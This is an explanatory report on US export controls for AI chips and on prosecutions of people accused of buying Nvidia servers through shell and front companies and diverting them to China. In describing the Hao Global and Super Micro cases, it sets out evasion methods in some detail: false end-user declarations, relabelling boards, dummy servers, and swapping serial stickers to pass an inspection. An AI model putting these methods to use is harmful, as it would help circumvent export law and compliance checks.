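# Shell companies and hidden ownership in the covert purchase of AI chips

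## What do US chip controls restrict, and who counts as the end user?

The covert purchase of AI chips means buying export-controlled processors through companies or people that hide who the chips are for. In October 2022, the United States began to require an export licence (government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or recipient) for advanced AI chips going to China. Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have since accused buyers of using front companies, making false statements about the final user and reselling chips through third countries. Most of the charges are unproven. The cases also raise the practical question of whether anyone could have traced the chips to the organisation that trained AI on them.

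### AI chips and why training takes so many

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the calculations behind AI models, which consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. It does thousands of these multiplications at once. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sells the A100, H100, H200 and B200, in order of increasing power.

Training a large model takes many chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. That is more than three centuries of work for one chip, or about two months for the 2,048 that DeepSeek had. The chips also need fast links because they exchange results throughout training.

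### The controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, issues the rules. The stated purpose of its October 2022 rule was to keep China from chips that could further "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", intelligence collection and surveillance (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

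BIS sets its limits by performance. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The first limits did not cover slower models such as the H800, but BIS closed that gap in October 2023. The controls also cover computers that contain restricted chips, such as a server with eight H100s.

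US chip controls also apply outside the United States. Contract manufacturers in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, so a law that covered only shipments from American ports would miss much of the trade. The controls therefore cover reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (a change of recipient or use inside one foreign country). The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to certain foreign-made items that depend on American technology or software. That rule still has worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Thai company that sends an H100 server on to Shanghai needs a US licence, even if it has never dealt with an American.

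Through 2024 and 2025, a seller could generally ship a server containing restricted AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence, provided the seller did not know that it was going on to China or to a Chinese-owned company. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

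Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to ship chips to China itself under a presumption of denial, meaning that a company could apply but should expect a refusal. On 15 January, a new rule in the Federal Register (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads and writes its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies for this review, but the B200 does not. The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that the total computing capacity of the product sent to China will not exceed half of the amount sent to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The change applies only to exports from the United States, so reexports to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

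The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Few of these chips seem to have arrived at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

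In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that a limited number had reached China by August under Chinese import licences, and that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. That allowance does not match the committee's later figure for Tencent.

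*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the rule, considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion (sending controlled goods to a user or destination that the government has not authorised). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller files certain reports. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

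None of this was in force when the 2024 and 2025 sales took place. Sellers then had almost no chance of getting a licence for China and usually didn't need one for Southeast Asia.

### From Nvidia to a tenant

A chip changes hands several times before anyone trains an AI model on it. Nvidia sells it to a server maker such as Dell, Super Micro or Lenovo, which typically builds eight into one machine. The server maker may sell that machine directly or through a distributor, which buys in bulk and resells. The buyer of record is the company named on the purchase order and invoice. It sends the server to a data centre, which has the power and cooling to run it and often belongs to someone else. The server's owner may then rent its computing power to a tenant, who logs in remotely.

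In one pending case that Gerut describes, an Atlanta man allegedly ordered 750 servers in October 2023 for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. The sale failed because of one company's compliance checks.

Each seller in the chain deals with one customer and mostly depends on that customer for information about later buyers and users. The tenant, who rents the chips' computing power, is at the far end of the chain. The law also largely did not cover renting until November 2026, because BIS had taken the view that supplying computing over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

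### What the law calls these parties

US export rules distinguish between the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and the end user, though one company may be all three. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the purchaser as the person abroad who has agreed to buy the item for delivery to the ultimate consignee. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines the ultimate consignee as the "principal party in interest located abroad who receives" the goods. The ultimate consignee cannot be a forwarding agent or other middleman, so a freight forwarder that takes possession only to pass the goods on is an intermediate consignee. The end user is the person abroad that "receives and ultimately uses" the goods.

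The definition of the end user requires someone to both receive and use the chips, which fits rented computing poorly. A tenant uses the chips without receiving them, while a data centre receives them and may only keep them running for others. Read literally, the definition excludes an organisation that trains a model on a rented server, and an exporter could fill in the form truthfully without mentioning it. BIS partly addressed this in its January 2026 rule by adding a separate category, "remote end users". Applicants who want case-by-case review must list the remote end users who will rent the chips if those users or their parent companies are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. This requirement applies to applications for sales to China, and a 2025 sale to Malaysia required no such list.

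A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of who is named in its records. A nominee is listed in those records as a director or shareholder but acts for someone else. A shell company has little or no business, staff or assets of its own. A front company uses an apparent business to hide its purpose or the people it serves.

A shell company has few or no offices, employees or customers of its own. Many shells are innocent, such as those investors set up to hold a single building or a batch of leased equipment. People often use "front" to mean the same thing, but the word implies concealment, and a front can have offices, employees and real customers.

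A company may be both a shell and a front, and a Florida case illustrates how prosecutors use the word "front". In the indictment behind the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, Janford allegedly never took part in a property deal. According to the indictment, Ho and Li owned and controlled the company themselves, so the alleged deception concerned what it did and where the chips were going.

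### One server, five names

An invented example shows how one server can have a different party in each role. In 2025 a server with eight H200s leaves a factory in California for Malaysia. Alder Trading, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, orders it and pays the invoice, which makes Alder the **buyer of record**. Alder immediately sells it to Birch Leasing, a Singapore company with no staff, which takes title and becomes the **legal owner**. The company register lists Paul Marsh, who works for a firm that sets up companies, as Birch's only shareholder. Marsh is a nominee for Clara Voss, the **beneficial owner**, who put up the money and collects the profit. The server stands in a hall in Johor run by Dunmore Data, which has physical possession and is the **holder**. Elmet AI, a company in Hangzhou, rents the server from Birch over the network and trains a model on it, which makes Elmet the **training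 party**.

This arrangement can work without anyone lying. Birch is a shell, but it is not a front as long as it really leases servers. The server sits in the same rack and does the same work either way, but if Alder assures the server maker that it will run the machine for its own Malaysian customers, that statement is false.

The table gives the names that each document would normally contain.

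| Document | Buyer of record (Alder) | Legal owner (Birch) | Beneficial owner (Voss) | Holder (Dunmore) | Training party (Elmet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and invoice | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, as delivery address | No |
| US export filing | Yes, if the exporter knows of no later recipient | If disclosed | No | If disclosed | No |
| Export licence application, where the law requires one | Yes, as purchaser | If disclosed | No | If disclosed | If disclosed |
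| Bill of sale from Alder to Birch | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company register entry for Birch | No | Yes | Only where the law demands it | No | No |
| Hosting contract | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rental contract | No | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes |

Exporters submit the export filing through the Automated Export System, a government database that has no entry for a purchaser or an end user, according to the trade blog Shipping Solutions. Licence applications have entries for both, but Alder's server didn't need a licence in 2025, so no one filed an application. If the server had come from a factory in Taiwan, there would have been no US export filing either.

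Even a careful exporter may not learn where its goods go after the first sale. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) describes a foreign buyer that resells goods and refuses, for competitive reasons, to identify its customers. An exporter who asks for their names has shown due diligence, but may not get an answer.

Signed declarations don't reliably fill the gap. The government has a form, but eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* limits the general requirement to licence applications for certain major military equipment. Sellers may ask for their own end-user certificates, but these rely on the buyer's word, and the three men in the case that Gerut describes allegedly faked them. The rental contract is the only document in the table certain to name Elmet, and in 2025 neither Birch nor Elmet had any routine duty to show it to the server maker or to BIS.

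## How did small US companies buy controlled chips for buyers in China?

A server maker can sell AI chips to a company in Texas without an export licence because the sale is domestic, as long as it doesn't know that the chips are going on to China. If the Texas company then ships them abroad, it becomes the exporter and fills in the shipping papers. Prosecutors say that several small American companies supplied buyers in China this way between 2022 and 2025. One told its supplier that the chips would stay in the United States. Others named customers or delivery companies in Southeast Asia, where most sales needed no licence at the time.

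One of these companies, Hao Global, and its owner have pleaded guilty. Most of what prosecutors say about the other defendants is accusation, made in indictments, which a grand jury of citizens approves, or in criminal complaints, which an investigator swears to at an earlier stage.

### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor, the Tampa company that did no property business, allegedly bought chips to order. According to the indictment, its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, and a third man, Jing Chen, first found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and a second American company that prosecutors did not name (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). One supplier was allegedly Brian Raymond, also a defendant, who was the sole owner of an Alabama electronics company with permission to sell Nvidia chips. If the charges are right, Janford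 did not have to deceive Raymond, because he was part of the scheme.

The Justice Department describes four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The A100s allegedly went through Malaysia, while the blocked shipments were bound for Thailand, according to StratNews Global's *U.S. Charges Four in Illegal Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Wire transfers from China totalling more than $3.89 million funded the scheme. None of the four defendants applied for a licence, and prosecutors say the four used fake contracts and false paperwork to hide where the chips were going.

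It isn't obvious why the company had a property name. A good front company claims a business that would explain its purchases, and a realtor has no reason to buy supercomputers. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, calling the company "a round peg in a square hole". Ho may have seen the problem. In the May before the arrests, Ho tried to add AI to the company's name by changing it to "Janford AI Solutions Realty".

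Agents arrested all four men in November 2025. When the Justice Department announced the case, it did not explain what first led investigators to Janford. Ho faces the most charges, including four counts of breaking the export control law and nine of money laundering. Raymond did not respond to Gerut's questions, and Gerut could not reach Ho, Li or Chen. Raymond had been a consultant for Corvex, a cloud computing company that was about to hire him as an employee. Corvex said it had no part in the alleged conduct and withdrew the job offer.

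### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, near Los Angeles. The company was founded shortly after the October 2022 controls began. Prosecutors allege that between then and July 2025 it exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without licences. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* does not identify the supplier. The chips allegedly included H100s, according to court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

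ALX made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. A forwarder's address reveals little about the final buyer. Prosecutors also say that ALX falsely described a December 2024 shipment of chips that needed a licence for export to China.

According to the Justice Department, the companies that supposedly received the goods never paid ALX. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid it instead, including one in China that sent $1 million in January 2024. No single outsider would normally have seen this mismatch, because forwarders handled the shipments, banks handled the transfers, and the US export filing doesn't record who pays. Investigators found it by comparing export records with ALX's business records.

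The mismatch is suggestive but could have an innocent explanation. Trading companies often have one office pay for goods that another receives, and a Hong Kong buyer could have wanted servers in Singapore. The messages on the defendants' phones are stronger evidence. Agents seized the phones when they searched ALX's office in the summer of 2025, and prosecutors say Geng and Yang had written to each other about shipping controlled chips through Malaysia to get around the law.

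By early August 2025, Geng had surrendered and Yang had been arrested. A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and set a hearing on whether to keep Yang in custody. Neither entered a plea at that first appearance, and the court scheduled their arraignment, where defendants normally plead, for 11 September.

### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

The best-documented case is Operation Gatekeeper, the government's name for an investigation centred on Houston. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, and the company itself pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reported that prosecutors announced the pleas that December and called them the first conviction in an AI chip smuggling case. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100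 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

Hao Global was a shell company. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said it "had virtually no assets or resources" (quoted in Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Yet it agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the server maker Lenovo, at an average of about $23,000 each. The news site The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from Hsu's plea agreement and other court papers.

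In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, so the order may have included 480 chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, unnamed in the court papers. In November, a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

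The customer for the second order was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. The order covered 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand, and he arranged to collect 32 baseboards first. BIS agents detained that shipment in Atlanta in February.

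The deposit shows how a company with no money could place an order of that size by passing on its customer's money. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China, according to the Justice Department. The Wire China found that the money came through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. A bank in Texas might therefore have seen a payment from Bangkok but not where the money came from before that.

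Lenovo says it made "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that lied about its identity, paperwork and compliance promises. The Wire China found no sign in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. The scheme was attractive because, on the first order, Lenovo was selling to a Texas company for a supposed American user, and no government official had to approve the sale.

#### The relabelling and the ransom

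After the Atlanta detention, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer who ran an IT company serving internet cafes and karaoke businesses, organised the work there. Workers allegedly covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. Gong gave them instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Investigators found five relabelled shipments. The exporters then declared the boards as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, and they probably went on to China.

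Besides Hsu, a vendor in Massachusetts supplied two consignments bound for a warehouse in New Jersey, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors also allege that the network used straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else, and told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries where no export licence was needed. The Justice Department does not identify these purchasers.

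The network collapsed because agents received a tip in early May 2025 that pallets of Nvidia chips in the New Jersey warehouse were going to China. They sent in an undercover agent two days later and then quietly removed the chips. Gong and the others seem to have concluded that thieves had taken them. On 20 May, a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips, on condition that a team could inspect them first.

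Benlin Yuan, co-chief executive of the Virginia data centre company Asiacom Americas, allegedly put that team of inspectors together. They came to a BIS warehouse on 27 May and compared the "SANDKYAN" boards with photographs of the originals while agents watched on cameras. An associate wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. The buyers returned the next day with three lorries, and agents detained the chips. Prosecutors also allege that Yuan agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China, and discussed what story to give the authorities about the real customer.

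Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026, according to The Wire China. Their lawyers did not respond to its questions. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

On the day prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Many of the chips in the case were H200s. Hsu's earlier exports remained illegal because they were unlicensed, but a Chinese company that wanted the same chips a year later could have tried to buy them openly.

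### Two cases from 2026

The charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English concern the failed $170 million order for 750 servers. Gerut reported that they wanted servers with A100s, H100s and A800s, a slower version of the A100 for the Chinese market. They allegedly used the names of companies in Thailand instead of setting up an American front. English placed the order as the supposed representative of one of these companies and signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China.

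English paid the seller, a California hardware company, more than $20 million in January 2024. That month English also asked it to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about the compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip manufacturer then could not verify the Thai end user, so the sale fell through. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English went back to the same seller in April with an order for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that sale also failed.

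The complaint relies mainly on messages that the three men allegedly sent each other. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a pitch that invited new partners to find customers or to act as a "pass through partner for customers in China". Zheng told him to delete every reference to China because it would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly said that other people had already heard the same details, Zheng replied that talk could not serve as evidence.

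Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. Gerut reported that in May Zheng was being held without bail and the government had until June to decide on formal charges. English's lawyer declined to comment, and Kelly did not respond. No chips reached China through either order.

Greg Lui's case involved much larger completed sales, if the allegations are true. Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) puts the value of the servers at over $300 million. Lui and others allegedly bought them in 2023 and 2024, provided false documents that named permitted users and destinations, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

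According to the indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. These alleged payments are strange for companies that earn their living by moving other people's cargo, just as it was strange that the delivery companies in ALX's case allegedly received the goods and paid nothing. In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Another alleged conspirator later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

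Agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiring to break the export control law, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors have not named the server maker. Earthmade's website advertises mostly Super Micro machines, but that doesn't establish where these servers came from. Lui and Earthmade had not commented when Kovar wrote about the arrest.

### What did the companies hide?

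The table compares the cases. Apart from the guilty pleas by Hsu and Hao Global, its entries describe allegations.

| Company or defendants | Supplier | Route to China | Hardware | Money | How it came to light | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor (Ho, Li) | Raymond's company and others | Malaysia; Thailand for the blocked exports | 400 A100s completed; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Over $3.89 million from China | No public explanation | Four men under indictment, November 2025 |
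| ALX Solutions (Geng, Yang) | Not public in the announcement | Singapore and Malaysia | H100s and others, in at least 21 shipments | Tens of millions of dollars in chips | Records review, office search, phones | Complaint, August 2025 |
| Hao Global (Hsu) | Lenovo | Singapore and Hong Kong; later New York and Canada | Over 7,000 H100s and H200s on order | $160 million in chips; over $50 million from China | Atlanta detention, then a tip and an undercover agent | Hsu and company guilty; Gong and Yuan plead not guilty |
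| Zheng, Kelly and English | California hardware company | Thailand | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, both failed | $170 million for the first order | Seller and chipmaker had doubts; investigators obtained texts | Complaints, March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer (Lui) | Not public | Malaysia and Singapore | Servers worth over $300 million | Over $176 million from Malaysian shipping companies | Includes a statement to a Malaysian official | Indictment, September 2026 |

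Some of these cases may have progressed. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, from 1 December 2026, covers five prosecutions and mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. It links only one plea to a named defendant, in a separate case over Super Micro servers.

Prosecutors do not claim that any of the American companies hid its owner. Ho and Li owned Janford, Hsu owned Hao Global and Lui owned Earthmade. Geng and Yang ran ALX as their own company. A seller could have learned who was behind each company and still not known that the chips were going to China.

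Ownership was less clear on the buying side than on the selling side. Hong Kong's records list Wang Lei as the sole owner of Fortune Global, Hao Global's second customer, but The Wire China found signs that a Shenzhen logistics company, Shengda Global Service Technology, controlled it. Someone had registered Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had described it as a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Representatives of both companies also allegedly joined the group chat about recovering the chips. This is decent evidence that the companies were closely connected, but it does not prove who owned Fortune Global. Shengda did not answer questions, and both companies' English-language websites went offline after the reporter wrote to Shengda.

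Every scheme allegedly hid that the goods were going to China. Of the American companies, only Janford allegedly misstated its line of business. Earthmade really was a computer reseller, so it had a much better reason to order servers. Hao Global hid its customer and gave two different false end users, one American and one Thai. Gong's alleged labels hid what the goods were, which would matter to a customs officer opening a box but not to Lenovo.

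The companies and shipping routes varied. Earthmade had an established trade, and the relabelled boards in the Houston case left through Canada. Dennis oversimplifies by describing four cases, including Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade, as one method in which a shell company buys the chips and a broker in Southeast Asia reroutes them. A seller that watched only for newly formed companies with customers in Malaysia would have missed both Earthmade and the Houston case.

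### Who received the chips, and who trained on them?

The chips usually can't be traced past the first buyer in China, and often not even that far. The Justice Department names no Chinese customer in its announcement of the Janford charges, nor does it name one for ALX or for the orders by Zheng, Kelly and English. In the Houston case, the Shenzhen company that bought the first 60 baseboards is not named. Fortune Global is named, but it is a logistics company and probably wanted the chips for somebody else.

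Prosecutors come closest to identifying an AI developer in the charges against Gong and Yuan, who both allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and of "a China-based AI technology company". The Justice Department does not name the AI company or explain whether it meant to use the chips, rent them out or resell them. Yuan's employer is a subsidiary of Beijing Asiacom, whose customers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, but no published evidence connects those four companies to these chips.

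Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, made the boldest claim about a recipient when he said that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. Kovar's account of the indictment identifies the recipient of the 27 servers only as a "China-based buyer". Both descriptions can be true, but Rozhavsky named no ministry, laboratory or military unit, and a statement in a press release carries less weight than a specific charge. The Janford indictment's passage on China's interest in AI for weapons and surveillance calls for the same caution, because it explains why the controls exist but does not trace any of the 400 A100s to the Chinese military.

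Investigators have not published who used the chips because prosecutors did not need to prove it. To convict someone of these export offences, prosecutors have to show that the defendant knowingly sent controlled goods towards China without the required licence, or conspired to do so. Investigators may know more than they have published.

For comparison, training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. If the first Hao Global shipment held 480 H100s, it could have supplied that much computing in about eight months. Janford's 400 A100s would have needed at least two and a half years, because each runs at less than a third of the speed of an H100. In theory, all 7,000 chips that Hsu agreed to buy could have done it in 17 days, but many never left the United States. Agents in Operation Gatekeeper seized more than $50 million worth,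 or roughly 2,200 chips at the prices Hsu paid.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like this one are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier developers need. He thinks research institutes or military users running simulations are more plausible customers. Nvidia disputes that the military would need smuggled chips, saying China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces, and calls building data centres from smuggled products "a nonstarter". Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, and its point about data centres does not rule out a university using a few hundred chips. Heim's suggestion is a reasonable guess based on the quantities, but it does not come from tracing the chips.

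A senior Trump administration official told Reuters anonymously in early 2026 that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. The Wire China cites that report as a sign that Chinese companies were still getting banned chips. Prosecutors identify older chips in the Janford, ALX, Houston and Thai cases, and nobody has publicly linked any of the defendants to DeepSeek.

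## What do prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case?

Prosecutors allege that people who worked for the server maker Super Micro helped deceive their own colleagues. The case is much larger than that of Hao Global, which had to deceive Lenovo to buy its chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor who worked as a broker. The charges concern about $2.5 billion worth of servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025.

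Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. On 8 December, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one in the same case. It adds a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, and connects the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose ownership has drawn questions.

The March indictment refers to Super Micro only as a US manufacturer. The company has acknowledged that the case is about two of its employees and a contractor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the men had deceived the company too.

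### How the sales allegedly worked

In the March charges, prosecutors identify the Southeast Asian buyer only as "Company-1." According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked closely with outside brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly told executives at Company-1 to order servers from Super Micro as if Company-1 wanted them for itself.

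Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company working for Company-1 then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained restricted H100, H200 and B200 chips.

The purchase orders correctly named Company-1 as the buyer, but prosecutors allege that it was falsely presented as the end user too. Most sales to Southeast Asia needed no licence at the time, so no official had to approve the orders, but Super Micro's own compliance staff did. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records to satisfy them. If the charges are right, a member of Super Micro's board already knew that Company-1 was not the end user.

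Sun's alleged job was to facilitate orders and keep the scheme hidden. Prosecutors say the men used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China the servers should go, and how to hide the arrangement from the compliance team and the US authorities.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything that Company-1 bought, which may be more than the value of what reached China. The Justice Department gives a firm figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. The failed Thai order in the Zheng case averaged about $227,000 per server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers, or 88,000 chips at eight per server. The real number is probably lower because B200 servers cost more, but it would still be far more than the 400 A100s that Janford allegedly exported.

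### Compliance holds and replica servers

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

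Data centre space on that scale is scarce. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 11,000 of them would need around 110 megawatts before cooling. A company that really ran that many servers would have at least one very large data centre that a visitor could inspect.

Prosecutors allege that Company-1 showed visitors a warehouse, and that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, physical copies that did not work, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro audited one rented warehouse in August 2025. By then the real servers had allegedly left for China.

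Some of the same copies were allegedly used again in December 2025 for an end-use check, a visit by the Commerce Department to confirm that the servers were at the location listed in the paperwork. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked the copies and used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the copies and their boxes. They then repacked the copies in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this, and the Justice Department has published stills. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

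The copies could work because a serial number on a sticker does not prove which machine it is attached to. An inspector who counts boxes and compares labels with an invoice may find that everything matches, but switching on a single machine would expose the trick. The Justice Department describes "an attempt to pass an inspection" but does not give the result, so it is unclear whether the Commerce officer was fooled.

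The warehouse might have raised questions even if the servers had been real, because Company-1 had supposedly bought them to use and they were still in boxes. A buyer may have an innocent reason to store servers, such as waiting for space in a data centre, but that would explain a few hundred machines better than thousands.

### Shao and the orders for Megaspeed

The December indictment describes another disguise. According to Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao coordinated shipments to China and used Shao-owned companies as a front. The orders appeared to be for those companies but were allegedly for Megaspeed and customers in China. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Shao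 also allegedly paid for servers.

In late February 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed. Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao to get servers for Megaspeed anyway, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of press reports and the official announcement. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Super Micro's compliance checks had kept Megaspeed from becoming a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Inquisitr does not report whether the Japanese company placed the order.

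If it is authentic and fairly translated, that message is the most damaging one Inquisitr describes, because it would show that Liaw knew who wanted the servers and was looking for a different name to put on the order. Several other messages are weaker evidence. On 1 April 2025, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business", which a salesman might write to any large customer. Later that month, Shao sent a group photograph that included Megaspeed's former chief executive, and Liaw asked whether it showed the Megaspeed boss's home. This suggests that Liaw associated Shao with Megaspeed, but not that either man was planning a shipment to China.

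Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. The following month, Liaw allegedly told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked Shao to "quickly order 256 servers". The quoted message does not identify a customer, so prosecutors will need other evidence to link the request to Megaspeed.

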